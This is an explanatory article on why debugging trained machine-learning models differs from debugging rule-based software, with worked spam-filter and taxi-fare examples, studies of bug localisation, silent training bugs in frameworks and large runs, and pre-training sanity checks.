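# How debugging a trained machine-learning model differs from debugging rule-based software

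## What does debugging mean when nobody wrote the rules?

Debugging means finding out why a computer program misbehaves and fixing it. In ordinary software, people write the instructions that the computer follows, so the cause of a wrong result is usually a line that a person can read and correct. In machine learning, a developer instead supplies examples, often pairs of an input and the desired output, and an automatic procedure adjusts a set of numbers until the resulting program, called the model, reproduces the examples well. Many spam filters, speech recognisers and chatbots are made this way. Nobody chose the individual numbers, so when the model gives a wrong answer, there may be no line to correct.

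Debugging a model differs in three main ways. Developers mostly repair a model by trial and error, changing the data or a setting, training again and measuring whether the result improved. A model's outputs are often probabilities, random samples or answers whose quality is a matter of degree, so a test cannot always compare them with a single right answer. A slight change to the input, or to the mix of inputs that users send, can also turn good answers into bad ones.

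Debugging a trained model and debugging rule-based software overlap. Ordinary programs also make random choices, run parts simultaneously that can interfere with each other, and depend on the machine they run on. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) separates "solid" faults, which engineers can trigger at will, from "elusive" ones, which they cannot. It classes most of the faults that remain in large, complex software as elusive because they surface only under rare combinations of internal state and outside requests. A model also runs inside ordinary software. *Machine Learning in Production* (Kästner, 2025) describes a transcription service in which one speech-recognition model sits among user accounts, payments, a database, a job queue and monitoring, any of which can fail as it would in a system without a model.

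### The ordinary sequence

An engineer begins by stating what the program should have done. Ko points out in the textbook chapter *Debugging* that without this, people will argue about whether anything is wrong at all. Ko's example is a program that should print the vowels in whatever text it receives. Given "abcdefg", it should print "ae", but it prints only "a". The engineer runs it again on the same text to reproduce the problem, then shortens the text as much as possible while the problem still occurs, and finds that "ae" alone is enough.

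Once the engineer has a small case, they look for the cause. They can step through the program from the beginning until it departs from the intended behaviour, or start at the line that produced the wrong output and work back through the lines that supplied its data. Ko argues that working backward guarantees success if the engineer checks every upstream cause, though that can mean checking a great many lines. In *Scientific Debugging*, Zeller treats the search as a series of experiments that end in a diagnosis, which is a theory that explains the failure and predicts that it will disappear after the fix. The engineer then changes the code and reruns the tests, including those that passed before, because a fix can break something that used to work, which is called a regression.

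In everyday use, "bug" can mean either a failure or a fault, and the difference matters for models. A failure is an observed output or action that is wrong by the standard set for the system. A fault is the underlying cause, such as a coding mistake, a mislabelled dataset or a bad training setting. (Ko calls this a "defect" and uses "fault" for the wrong internal state that a defect produces.) A fault can lie dormant for years until some input activates it. Avižienis and colleagues define a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of a wrong internal state, which implies that someone has to decide which cause counts as the fault. Localisation is finding which part of the code, data, settings or model causes a failure.

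To notice a failure, one needs a test oracle, which is whatever decides whether an output is right. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to work by William Howden in 1978. The paper formally defines an oracle as a function that takes a record of what the tester did and what the system returned, and gives true or false. The function may give no verdict for some records, and a looser version gives a number between 0 and 1. A written specification or an earlier version of the program can serve as an oracle, and a crash counts as wrong even without a specification. Where none of these is enough, a person has to judge the output, which is normal in much of industry, where testers rarely have a formal specification.

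### How training makes a program

In a spam filter, the data are messages that people have already marked as spam or legitimate. The architecture is the form of the calculation that turns a message into a verdict, with blanks for numbers called weights. A small filter may have one weight for each word it checks for, while a large neural network, which passes its input through many layers of weighted sums, has billions.

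A loss function measures the disagreement between the model's outputs and the human labels as a single number, where lower is better. To reduce the loss, the optimiser calculates which direction to move each weight, moves them all a little, and repeats this many times. Before training, the developer chooses the hyperparameters, which are settings that the data do not determine, such as how far the weights move at each step (the learning rate). A random seed fixes the chance elements of the run, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Training produces a file of weights, and the program consists of this file and the architecture.

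Giray (2020), in *A Software Engineering Perspective on Engineering Machine Learning Systems*, describes training as a search through a large space of candidate programs for one that scores well. The developer controls which programs the search covers and how it scores them, but does not write the program it selects. Any part of this process can therefore contain a fault. Isbell, Littman and Norvig (Communications of the ACM, 2023) list mistakes in the learning algorithm's code, invalid or unrepresentative data, an incomplete statement of the objective, and poor hyperparameters. They add that two training runs may give different results because many learning algorithms involve randomness.

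### One blocked message, two filters

Suppose a dental clinic emails a patient: "Your appointment is on Monday. Parking is free. Click here to confirm." The spam filter blocks the message, even though the clinic is in the patient's address book.

In the first version of the filter, a programmer wrote three rules. The filter blocks a message if the subject is all capitals, if the text contains both "free" and "click", or if a program is attached. When the filter wrongly blocks a message, the log shows that the second rule fired. The programmer adds an exception to that rule for senders in the address book, runs the message through again, and it arrives. The exception can change the verdict only on messages that contain both words and come from a sender in the address book. The programmer knows this from reading the rule, before running any tests.

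Something very close to this happened on 1 January 2010 to SpamAssassin, an open-source filter that adds up points from many rules. Sebenste (2010) asked on a mailing list why good mail was landing in spam that morning. One message had scored 5.2 points against a limit of 5.0, and the filter's report showed that 3.4 of those points came from a rule described as "The date is grossly in the future." Lysis quoted the faulty line in *FH_DATE_PAST_20XX scores on all mails dated 2010 or later*, a report to the developers of the Ubuntu operating system. The line matched every year from 2010 to 2099. That range was reasonable when 2010 was far off, but once the year began, the rule added points to correctly dated mail.

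The repair changed one character, a 1 to a 2, so that the pattern began at 2020. One volunteer then checked the new version on mail dated 2009, 2010 and 2020. The same day, O'Shea (2010), in *Apache SpamAssassin Y2K10 Rule Bug*, told administrators in a hurry that they could also switch the rule off with one line in a settings file. The repair was easy but temporary, and anyone who read the new pattern could see that it would go wrong in the same way ten years later.

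The second version of the clinic's filter uses logistic regression, one of the simplest methods for learning to sort things into two classes; Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give it a chapter. It computes a score and converts the score into a probability of spam:

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Each x is 1 if the message has a certain feature and 0 if it does not. Each w is the weight of that feature, and b, the bias, is the score of a message with none of the features. The filter blocks a message when p exceeds 50%. In this example, training produced a bias of −0.8 and weights of 1.8 for "free", 1.6 for "click", −0.9 for "appointment" and −1.2 for a sender in the address book. The clinic's message has all four features, so z = −0.8 + 1.8 + 1.6 − 0.9 − 1.2 = 0.5, which makes p 62%, and the filter blocks the message.

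Nothing in this message shows which of the five numbers to change. "Free" and "click" are in fact more common in spam, and the other two features are more common in legitimate mail. Lowering any one of the numbers by 0.6 would let the message through.

The usual remedy is to label the message as legitimate and train on it. With the standard loss function for logistic regression, the optimiser subtracts η(p − y)x from each weight, where η is the learning rate and y is the correct label, 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate. It updates the bias the same way, with x set to 1. With η = 0.2, a single step on the clinic's message lowers all four weights and the bias by 0.2 × 0.62, or about 0.12. A second message, in which a stranger offers a "free appointment" with an investment adviser, is spam and has two of the four features.

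| | Before | After one step |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | −0.80 | −0.92 |
| "free" | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| "click" | 1.60 | 1.48 |
| "appointment" | −0.90 | −1.02 |
| Sender in address book | −1.20 | −1.32 |
| Clinic's message | 62%, blocked | 47%, delivered |
| Stranger's offer | 52%, blocked | 43%, delivered |

The step that let the clinic's message through also let through a piece of spam that nobody was checking. Real retraining uses the whole dataset, so the other examples partly reverse the change in the weights, and the damage may be smaller or affect different messages. But messages still share weights, so correcting the verdict on one can change the verdicts on others. To find out which verdicts have changed, the developer has to run the old and new filters on a large set of labelled messages and compare the results.

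SpamAssassin also adds up points, so part of the difference between the two filters is who picked the numbers. But a person could check the SpamAssassin rule against a single message, because it was supposed to match only dates in the future. On 1 January 2010 it matched that day's date, which showed that the rule was at fault. A weight of 1.8 for "free" can't be checked against a single message, because whether it is a good weight depends on the other weights and on the results over many messages.

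In *A Plan for Spam*, Graham (2002) describes spending about six months writing rules by hand to filter real mail.Eliminating messages that contained the word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam in the collection and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the good mail, but the last few percent of spam proved very hard to catch, and stricter rules blocked more legitimate messages. Graham then counted how often each word occurred in about 4,000 spam and 4,000 legitimate messages, and combined the resulting probabilities. This method is simpler than logistic regression because it estimates each word's probability separately. The new filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and blocked no good ones. One of its best indicators of spam was "ff0000", the web code for bright red, which Graham had not thought to use in a rule.

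Graham could still inspect the filter by listing the fifteen words that decided any given verdict. One spam message got through because it happened to contain "perl", "python" and other programming terms, which were common in his legitimate mail. He could trace the error to those exact words, but there was no wrong entry to correct, because the word counts and the arithmetic were right. Graham instead proposed a different design that would count pairs of words such as "money back".

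### What counts as a fault in a learned program

Santhanam, Farchi and Pankratius gave an early general account of this difficulty in *Engineering Reliable Deep Learning Systems* (2019). In traditional engineering, they wrote, designers know what each unit of a program should do before anyone builds it, and a defect is a departure from that intended behaviour. A deep learning system, which learns using many-layered neural networks, has examples instead of a written specification. They wrote that "data is the new specification" and concluded that there is "no simple definition of a bug". Debugging is complex, they said, because a model's behaviour can come from the training data as well as from the code that training inferred, and a model with error-free code may still be unfit for its purpose.

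They also saw trouble at the reproduction step. Teams often could not keep their training data, because of its size, restricted access or licence terms, and so could not rebuild the model they needed to examine. Data scientists were assembling models ad hoc, with little attention to software engineering. They proposed a discipline of "AI engineering", with better tools for handling data, checks for declining performance after release, certification, and statistical measures of correctness modelled on quality control in factories. Theirs is a position paper and reports no experiment, but surveys of the time support the complaint about tools. Giray reviewed 141 studies published up to the end of 2020 and found no area of software engineering with mature tools for machine learning.

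The line about bugs is too strong, though, because "bug" can mean either a fault or a failure. The blocked message from the clinic is a failure by any reasonable standard, and the patient can recognise it without a specification. It is harder to say whether the filter contains a fault or is a good filter that occasionally misclassifies a message.

Kästner observes that full, formal specifications are also rare in ordinary software, where engineers rely on vague descriptions, conversation and a lot of testing. He compares two functions. One computes a taxpayer's deductions, and its description cites the section of the tax code that settles every case. The other returns the text spoken in an audio file. Everyone understands what this second function should do, but its description doesn't specify how many misheard words are acceptable, and a number acceptable for a podcast would be too high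 for a doctor's notes. Software engineers still disagree about whether learned components require new methods or a stricter use of the old ones.

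## Why are the causes of a model's failure harder to locate?

A fault in a trained model can lie in more places than a fault in an ordinary program. In the essay *Why is machine learning 'hard'?*, Zayd Enam argues that when an ordinary program misbehaves, the fault is in the algorithm (the method the programmer chose) or the implementation (the code that carries it out). Machine learning adds two more possible sources of failure, the model and the data, and the system works only if all four are right.

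Enam's example is logistic regression, the method behind the clinic's second spam filter. An algorithm fault might be an update rule that moves the weights in the wrong direction. An implementation fault might be code that looks for "free" and misses "FREE". A data fault might be spam that someone labelled as legitimate. A model fault occurs when the model's form can't express the pattern. For example, a filter that adds up one weight per word can't give extra points to "money back" as a phrase.

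If each dimension has n ways to go wrong, Enam counts n² combinations for an ordinary program and n⁴ for a learned model. With n = 10, that is 100 combinations compared with 10,000.

### Do the possibilities really multiply?

An engineer faces n⁴ combinations only if the final result is the only evidence. Similarly, a lock with four ten-digit dials can take 10,000 tries because it opens only when all four digits are right, but 40 tries would be enough if each dial clicked at its correct digit. If the engineer can check each dimension separately, the work is closer to 4n, compared with 2n for an ordinary program. When n is 10, the work therefore doubles instead of growing a hundredfold. Enam's count also allows for faults in all four dimensions at once, whereas a single fault has only 40 candidates when n is 10.

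A developer can run some separate checks, such as reading a sample of the labels, or working out one weight update by hand and comparing it with the code's result. Enam concedes that machine learning also supplies extra signals, such as plots of the loss on training and test data and summaries of intermediate calculations. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from a score called the reward signal. AgileRL's *Debugging Reinforcement Learning* offers "probe environments" for this setting, which are simple tasks for locating errors and confirming that an algorithm learns at all.

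Two dimensions are also too few for much ordinary software. *Revelio* (2021), a paper on programs that run across many machines, examined one company's debugging records. On average, the company's developers had to explore five subsystems and issue eight queries to find the root cause of a problem.

The figure of 10,000 is therefore a worst case. The actual number is lower when the symptoms indicate which dimension to check.

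### One symptom, several possible causes

The symptoms of a model's failure often don't reveal the cause. While training neural networks, Enam saw the loss fall as expected but jump back up at regular intervals, a pattern that suggests something odd in the data. After much trial and error, Enam found that the code had not shuffled the training set properly, which made it "an implementation issue that looked like a data issue". The optimiser works through the data in small batches. If a spam filter's training file lists all the legitimate mail first and all the spam after it, the model adjusts to one kind, does badly when the other arrives, and repeats this on every pass. The loss can jump this way even when every example and label is correct.

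Marin, an open-source project that trains language models, had a similar problem with a model of 32 billion weights. Late in training, the loss on the training data moved to a new level and stayed there, while the loss on held-out text didn't change. The team normally saw this when they changed the mix of data, but this time they hadn't. They suspected the shuffle, which put example number (ax + b) mod N at position x in the training order, where N is the number of examples and a and b are fixed. With ten examples, a = 3 and b = 0, the order is 0, 3, 6, 9, 2, 5, 8, 1, 4, 7. With a = 1, the examples stay in their original order, so a badly chosen a can fill a batch with related text.

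The team retrained from an earlier saved copy of the model with a better shuffle, and the shift did not return. But they also replaced some of the mathematics data at the same time, so the result doesn't show which change prevented the shift, although the shuffle is the more likely explanation.

Earlier in the same run the loss had kept spiking, and the team first treated this as a problem with the optimiser. They limited the size of the updates, skipped unusually large ones, and later tried a different optimiser, but the spikes continued. The spikes stopped when the team changed the architecture, adding a step that keeps certain internal values within a steady range. The fault therefore seems to have been in the model, though the team noted that the developers of Llama 3 appear to have trained much larger models without this step, so better hyperparameters might have worked too. If either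 of two changes would cure the failure, which one to call the fault is partly a matter of choice.

When training runs on thousands of processors, the hardware can also be at fault. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) classifies one month of incidents in large training jobs by cause. Of 62 illegal memory accesses, 41 came from the users' code and 21 from the infrastructure. Of 26 jobs that stopped making progress without crashing, 5 came from code and 21 from infrastructure. A loss that turns into "not a number", the computer's marker for an undefined result, can come from bad data, a coding mistake or a processor that miscalculates. Because processors share their updates during training, one corrupted value can spread to all of them, making its source hard to find. In one case, engineers needed more than eight hours of stress testing to find the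 faulty machines.

When quicker checks fail, ByteDance's system removes a whole group of suspect machines and carries on without locating the fault exactly. This works because one machine can replace another, but it would not help a developer who needs to know which labels are wrong.

The same difficulty continues after release. For *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), Shankar, Garcia and colleagues interviewed 18 machine-learning engineers. Most of the bugs they described were one-offs. One engineer had forgotten to remove apostrophes and other special characters from text, another found a corrupted value standing in for missing data, and a third discovered that half the entries in one field had been missing for a long time. The symptoms were similar, and a common one was much lower accuracy in use than in testing. By contrast, 94% of the bugs at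 the company described in *Revelio* fell into a small number of recurring categories. Interviews and company records aren't directly comparable, but an engineer who has seen the same few causes before can better guess where to look.

### Waiting for the result

Each check can also take far longer. A programmer who edits a rule in a spam filter sees the effect within seconds. Enam puts the usual wait in machine learning at tens of hours or days, because the developer has to retrain the model to test a fix. At ten hours a run, 40 checks one after another would take almost 17 days, and 10,000 would take more than 11 years. This makes checks that don't require training, such as reading labels, more important.

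Rahtz (2018) writes in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* that when feedback is fast, trying the first idea that comes to mind takes less effort than thinking carefully about the alternatives. But when each run takes ten hours, a developer who works this way can spend a week on wrong guesses. Rahtz became more productive by running fewer experiments and thinking longer about each, sometimes for several days. The project still took eight months instead of the planned three. One fault, in how the code scaled the rewards and the pixel data, took a couple of months to find, partly because the network that received the pixels was predicting accurately.

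Developers can run several experiments at once, but Enam points out that none of these experiments can then build on what another has shown. The engineers Shankar and colleagues interviewed had enough computing power to run many experiments in parallel, but found them too hard to keep track of. Several did better when they used each result to choose the next experiment.

### Changing one part changes the others

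The four dimensions produce similar symptoms, and in a trained model they also affect one another. Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015), in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, call this entanglement and sum it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". They apply the principle to input features, hyperparameters, data selection and almost anything else a developer can adjust.

Suppose a taxi meter charges 3 to start, 2 per kilometre and 1 per minute. A developer who doesn't know the tariff fits a linear regression to four trips, which finds the weights that give the smallest total squared error.

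| Kilometres | Minutes | Fare | Fare predicted from distance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 14 | 15 |
| 4 | 15 | 26 | 23 |
| 6 | 13 | 28 | 31 |
| 8 | 21 | 40 | 39 |

With both features, the regression recovers the tariff exactly:

fare = 3 + 2 × kilometres + 1 × minutes

If the developer removes the minutes and trains again, the best fit is:

fare = 7 + 4 × kilometres

The weight on distance has doubled, although the distances are unchanged and correct. On these trips, each extra kilometre comes with two extra minutes on average, so the weight on distance now includes the price of those two minutes. In general, the new weight is w₁ + w₂s, where w₁ and w₂ are the old weights on distance and time, and s is the slope of minutes against kilometres. Here that is 2 + 1 × 2 = 4.

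Suppose a taxi covers 8 kilometres on an empty road at night in 9 minutes. The meter shows 28 and the model predicts 39. The missing feature causes the error, but an engineer who inspects the model will notice the weight on distance, because it is twice the real price per kilometre. The distance data and the code that reads them are both correct.

A change does not always affect everything else in the model. If time and distance had been uncorrelated on these trips, s would be zero and the weight on distance would have stayed at 2. How far a change spreads depends on how strongly the features are correlated. A developer can measure that in a small model, but it is much harder to measure in a neural network with billions of weights.

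In ordinary software, programmers keep changes from spreading by dividing a program into parts that interact only through fixed interfaces. Sculley and colleagues argue that such boundaries are hard to maintain in machine learning because the model's behaviour depends on outside data. In one of their examples, another team supplies an input that is consistently wrong, and the model learns to compensate for the error. When that team corrects the input, the model's predictions suddenly change, so an engineer looking for the cause has to consider corrections to the data as well as new errors. Compilers can list which pieces of code depend on which, but Sculley and colleagues found far fewer tools that do this for data. Their account draws on experience at Google and doesn't measure how often these problems occur.

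Entanglement also makes the usual test of a diagnosis less reliable, which is to make the fix and see whether the failure disappears. Rahtz found a coding mistake in dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Correcting it broke training completely, even though the network's prediction accuracy looked the same. A developer who judged the correction by this result would have concluded that the original code was right.

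### A measured difference

*Towards Understanding the Challenges of Bug Localization in Deep Learning Systems* (Jahan, Shah and Rahman, 2024) is the best direct comparison of localisation in the two kinds of software. The researchers collected 2,365 bugs from deep-learning systems and 2,913 from other software, all written in Python, and tested four techniques on 1,795 bugs from each group. Each technique takes a bug report and ranks a project's source files from most to least suspicious. BugLocator compares the words in the report with those in each file and looks for similar past reports. BLUiR matches the report against the names of functions and variables and other parts of the code. BLIA also uses the project's history and the function calls recorded in a crash. DNNLOC combines word matching with a neural network.

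The main measure is mean average precision. Suppose a bug report involves two faulty files and a technique ranks them first and fourth. At the first position, one file out of one is faulty, which gives a precision of 1. At the fourth, two out of four are faulty, which gives 0.5. The average precision for this bug report is therefore 0.75. If the same files were ranked fifth and tenth, it would be 0.2. The final score is the mean of the average precisions for all bug reports.

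| Technique | Other software | Deep-learning systems | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| BugLocator | 0.459 | 0.314 | 31.6% |
| BLUiR | 0.385 | 0.257 | 33.2% |
| BLIA | 0.539 | 0.355 | 34.1% |
| DNNLOC | 0.595 | 0.408 | 31.4% |

The drop is about the same size across four methods. It matters less to an engineer willing to open several files. DNNLOC ranked a faulty file first for 62% of the reports on other software and 47% of those on deep-learning systems, but it ranked one in the top ten for 86% and 79%, respectively.

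To explain the gap, Jahan and colleagues read 385 bug reports from deep-learning systems and 385 from other software, and recorded where each bug originated. They classed 40% of the deep-learning bugs as "extrinsic", compared with 10.65% of the others. An extrinsic bug comes from outside the project's own code changes, for instance from the hardware, the operating system, another team's library or a changed requirement. One report described a translation model that ran on a computer's first graphics processor but failed on the second. Bugs involving these processors were the hardest to locate, and 82% of them were extrinsic. A technique that searches the project's files is of little help with such bugs.

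Extrinsic bugs, which originate outside the project's own code, may account for much of the gap. When the researchers tested only bugs that began in the project's own code, DNNLOC scored 0.486 on deep-learning systems and 0.505 on other software, while BLUiR scored slightly higher on deep-learning systems. However, these figures come from small samples and fit poorly with the main results. On the other software, every technique scored lower on both extrinsic and non-extrinsic bugs than on all bugs together, which could not happen if the samples were representative.

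It is also unclear whether learning itself is responsible. About a third of the bugs in the deep-learning systems had nothing to do with deep learning, and 48% of those were extrinsic, compared with 22% of the bugs in training. Reliance on special hardware and fast-changing libraries could explain this pattern, but ordinary software can have similar dependencies. *An Empirical Study on Improving LLM-Based Issue Classification through Domain-Informed Analysis* (2026) studies extrinsic bugs in npm, a large collection of JavaScript packages, because these packages rely on deep, changing networks of other packages.

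The study also covers less than its title suggests. Jahan and colleagues scored the techniques on frameworks, libraries and tools for building models, but not on applications. Every bug they scored had been fixed by changing a source file. The clinic's blocked message could not be fixed that way, because the code is correct and the unwanted behaviour is in the weights. The drop of about a third therefore measures how much harder it is to find faults in the software around models, and cannot be extended to faults in what a model has learned.

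Many developers now never see the training data. *When Agents Fail*, a 2026 study of bugs in programs that use language models to carry out tasks, found that faults in the format of data made up 2.2% of the bugs, compared with 25% in an earlier study of deep-learning systems. Developers of these programs usually use a model that another organisation has trained, so they have fewer datasets in which to make such mistakes. But if a failure does come from the training data, they may have no way to inspect that data.

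## Why do training errors go unnoticed, and how are they caught?

When ordinary code goes wrong, it often stops. If a programmer misspells a function's name in the clinic's spam filter, the program halts with an error message that identifies the line. A silent error lets the program finish normally but makes its result wrong or worse. Ordinary programs have silent errors too, but they are especially hard to notice in training, because the optimiser lowers the loss using whatever data and calculations the program supplies, including faulty ones.

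Suppose the lookup function runs but gives the opposite answer, 1 for strangers and 0 for people in the address book. In the rule-based filter, the exception for known senders now applies to strangers, so the filter blocks the clinic's message again and the patient complains. In the learned filter, training changes this feature's weight from −1.2 to +1.2 and the bias from −0.8 to −2.0, so every message gets the same probability as before. The fault does no harm until someone corrects the function without retraining the filter.

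Now suppose the function always returns 0. The update for each weight is proportional to the value of its feature, so this weight never changes, and the filter learns from the three words alone. The loss still falls and the filter still catches most spam. It performs worse than it would if the function worked, but the error can go unnoticed because nobody knows how well the filter should perform.

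Karpathy's *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019) gives examples from larger networks. Developers often add mirror images of photographs to the training data. If the label depends on direction, as with an arrow pointing left, the code must change the label too. When it doesn't, the network can still work fairly well, because it can learn to recognise mirrored pictures and reverse its answers for them. A developer may also try to cap the size of the gradient, the list of slopes showing how the loss changes with each weight, but cap the loss instead. A loss held at a fixed ceiling has a slope of zero, so the examples with the largest errors stop influencing training.

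### Silent bugs in the frameworks

Most developers build models with a framework, a library that supplies the layers, loss functions and optimisers. A fault in the framework can affect everyone who uses it. In *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks*, Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021) were the first to study silent bugs in the framework TensorFlow empirically, looking at its simpler interface, Keras. They reviewed 1,168 closed bug reports and kept 77 that described a silent, reproducible bug that the framework's developers had since fixed. Wrong calculations were the largest group, at 30%.

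One of these bugs affected the average loss. Suppose three examples are split into a batch of two with a mean loss of 10 and a batch of one with a loss of 9. The correct mean is (2 × 10 + 1 × 9) / 3, or about 9.67. Keras averaged the batch means without weighting them by batch size, so it reported 9.5, which looks plausible unless someone checks the calculation. The optimiser used the right values, so the bug did not affect the model, but a developer comparing losses across batch sizes would have been using wrong numbers.

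In another case, a user trained a model on four examples to 100% accuracy, but when they saved and reloaded it, the accuracy fell to 50%. Tambon and colleagues attribute this to weights that changed on loading. But the output they reprint shows that the loss was still zero, which is possible only if the model gives the correct class almost all of the probability for every example. The fault is therefore more likely to be in the accuracy calculation than in the weights.

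This study could include only bugs that somebody had noticed. In *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) looked for unnoticed bugs by having a language model adapt old bug reports into tests for similar functions. They found 31 silent bugs in PyTorch, another widely used framework, and 74% of them had existed for more than three years. A common automatic test, which compares the results of the same calculation on two kinds of processor, would have missed 96% of these bugs. The researchers sorted silent bugs into nine types and concluded that eight have no general test oracle, so a tester has to work out the right answer case by case.

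### A trillion tokens with the wrong seed

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) documents a silent error in a large open training run. The company was training SmolLM3, a language model with 3 billion weights, on 384 processors and planned to use 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). For two days the logs looked normal, with the loss falling and scores on standard tests rising. After about a trillion tokens, the team compared the scores with those of its previous model, SmolLM2, at the same stage. SmolLM3 was doing worse, even though it had nearly twice as many weights and better data.

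The team had already tested each change to the architecture and the data in smaller runs, so few possible causes remained. One was tensor parallelism, which splits individual layers across processors. SmolLM2 had fit on one processor, but SmolLM3 needed two. The team trained a model of SmolLM2's size with SmolLM3's design and data, both with and without the split. The split version had a higher loss and lower scores. Its two processors were using the same random seed, so the two parts of each split layer started with correlated weights instead of independent ones. The team fixed this by adding each processor's number to the seed.

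The team found the fault within a day of noticing the gap, but it had to restart the run and discard the training done on the trillion tokens. The results of its smaller tests of the 3-billion-weight model had seemed reasonable. Those tests had also used tensor parallelism, so they all had the same fault, and comparing them with one another could not reveal it.

Test scores can miss silent errors too. When Hugging Face was turning SmolLM3 into a chat assistant, its code for processing the training conversations deleted every system message, the opening instruction that tells an assistant how to behave. The team discovered this by chatting with the model.

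### Checks before a long run

A developer can rule out many silent errors with little compute before a full training run. Nobody knows what the final loss should be, so each check is a smaller test whose correct result is known in advance.

The first is the loss before any training. A model that has learned nothing should give each of C classes a probability of 1/C. The usual loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, so it should start near

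−ln(1/C) = ln(C)

A classifier that starts by giving every class the same probability should have an initial loss of 2.30 for ten classes and 0.69 for two. A much higher value suggests that the starting weights are too large or that the code adds up the losses in a batch instead of averaging them. If one class is rare, Karpathy advises setting the bias to match its frequency. For a spam filter whose mail is 10% spam and which starts by giving every message a 10% chance of being spam, the expected loss is 0.33. Checking the initial loss cannot detect wrong labels when the classes start out equally likely, because the loss is then the same whatever the labels are.

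Next, the developer trains the network on a handful of examples, perhaps only two, until the loss is close to zero. Any network of reasonable size can memorise two examples, so if the loss stays high, the fault lies somewhere between the input and the weight update, for instance in a layer that the gradient never reaches. Success rules out a complete break, but it doesn't show that the labels are correct, because a network can memorise wrong labels just as easily.

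It can also memorise two examples with a gradient that is only roughly right. A numerical gradient check tests the gradient directly by moving one weight w slightly in each direction and measuring the loss L:

slope ≈ (L(w + h) − L(w − h)) / 2h

For the legitimate message in the clinic's filter, the update rule gives a slope of 0.62 for the weight of the word "free". To check this, the developer raises the weight by 0.01, which makes the loss 0.9803, and then lowers it by 0.01 from its original value, which makes the loss 0.9679. The difference between the losses divided by 0.02 is 0.62, which matches the update rule. This rules out a wrong derivative at the weights the developer tests, but not a wrong loss function, since both calculations would use it. Each weight needs two extra evaluations of the loss, so for a large network the developer checks only a sample of the weights.

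Training on shuffled labels can reveal whether the answers are leaking into the inputs. The developer assigns the labels at random before any other processing, trains the model and measures its accuracy on held-out data. Random labels have no real relationship to the inputs, so with ten equally common classes, accuracy should be about 10%. If it is 30%, the model is getting the labels some other way, such as from an input column that the code calculates from the label. Training loss can't reveal such a leak because large networks can memorise random labels. Karpathy recommends a related test that replaces every input with zeros. A model trained on the real inputs should do better than one trained on zeros, and if it doesn't, it is probably not using its inputs.

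If a trusted implementation of the model exists, the developer can load the same weights into both implementations, give them the same input and compare the results layer by layer. This exposes misunderstandings of the design that the developer's own tests might repeat. Some training systems already contain two implementations. In reinforcement learning for language models, one program generates text and another trains on it, and both should assign the same probabilities to the same words. NVIDIA's *DTensor Tensor Parallel Accuracy Issue* reports that the difference between these probabilities spiked severely when developers turned on tensor parallelism for a Qwen3 model.

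Finally, the developer converts the numbers back into pictures or text just before they enter the network, to see exactly what the model receives. Karpathy calls this the only "source of truth" and says it has revealed countless faults in data preparation. The mirrored pictures with unchanged labels would pass the checks on starting loss, memorisation and gradients, but a person who looked at a few of them would see the mistake. Reading the data would also reveal that system messages had been deleted. A person can read only a small sample, though, so a fault in one example out of 100,000 will probably go unnoticed.

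### Rounding error or bug?

For training that runs on several processors, *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) automates the comparison with a trusted implementation. That implementation is a small version of the model running on a single processor, where the code is simpler and mistakes are less likely.

Even two correct programs will not give exactly the same results. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, 10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶ + 1 gives 1, while 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶ gives 0. Splitting a model across processors changes the order, and large models use 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers, which are rounded much more coarsely. Developers who compare loss curves usually allow a difference of a few per cent, but that figure is a guess.

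TTrace measures the effect of rounding first. It runs the reference twice, the second time with inputs altered by about one machine epsilon, the relative size of a single rounding error. It then compares the tensors, the arrays of numbers that pass between parts of the network, using

relative difference = ‖A − B‖ / ‖A‖

where ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For A = (3, 4) and B = (3, 4.05), this is 0.05 / 5, or 1%. The differences between the two reference runs supply a threshold for each tensor. TTrace then runs one training step of the distributed program with the same starting weights and data, puts the split tensors back together, and flags any that differ from the reference by more than the threshold.

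The method depends on rounding errors staying small as they pass through the network. The researchers prove that if no layer magnifies small changes by much, the expected difference in the output grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers. They also prove that the layers of a transformer, the design behind most language models, very probably meet this condition while their weights are still random. In experiments on networks of up to 128 layers, rounding differences stayed near machine epsilon, while the two bugs they plotted caused differences about 100 times as large.

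A mistake in the first layer also makes the later layers' results wrong. To find the source, TTrace gives each module the same input in the tested program and the reference, so that an error in one module can't spread to the next. In one test, the program split the table of word representations across processors, and an incorrect mask selected the wrong entries. The loss took 4,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, to differ from the reference by 3%. TTrace identified the bug in one step and 54 seconds.

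It detected all 11 known silent bugs that the researchers reproduced from two NVIDIA training libraries and found three new ones, which NVIDIA confirmed. But it can't detect a mistake that the reference shares, and checking a single step at the start won't expose a fault that appears only later. TrainVerify (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) needs no rounding threshold because it proves mathematically that a plan for splitting the work is equivalent to the model's specification. The proof covers only the plan, so a faulty processor could still spoil the run.

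### Rules that a correct run obeys

During training, most teams watch the loss and a few other overall measurements, which Jiang and Huang's *Beyond Loss and Accuracy* (2026) describes as coarse, noisy and of little use for diagnosis. In 2022, developers trained BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion weights, on 384 processors for three and a half months. The program split most layers across processors but gave each processor a full copy of some small layers, and those copies were supposed to stay identical. A fault in the optimiser capped the gradients for these small layers on the first processor only, so the copies drifted apart. The loss and accuracy looked normal, and the fault went unnoticed for 10 days, until the team found it while investigating something else.

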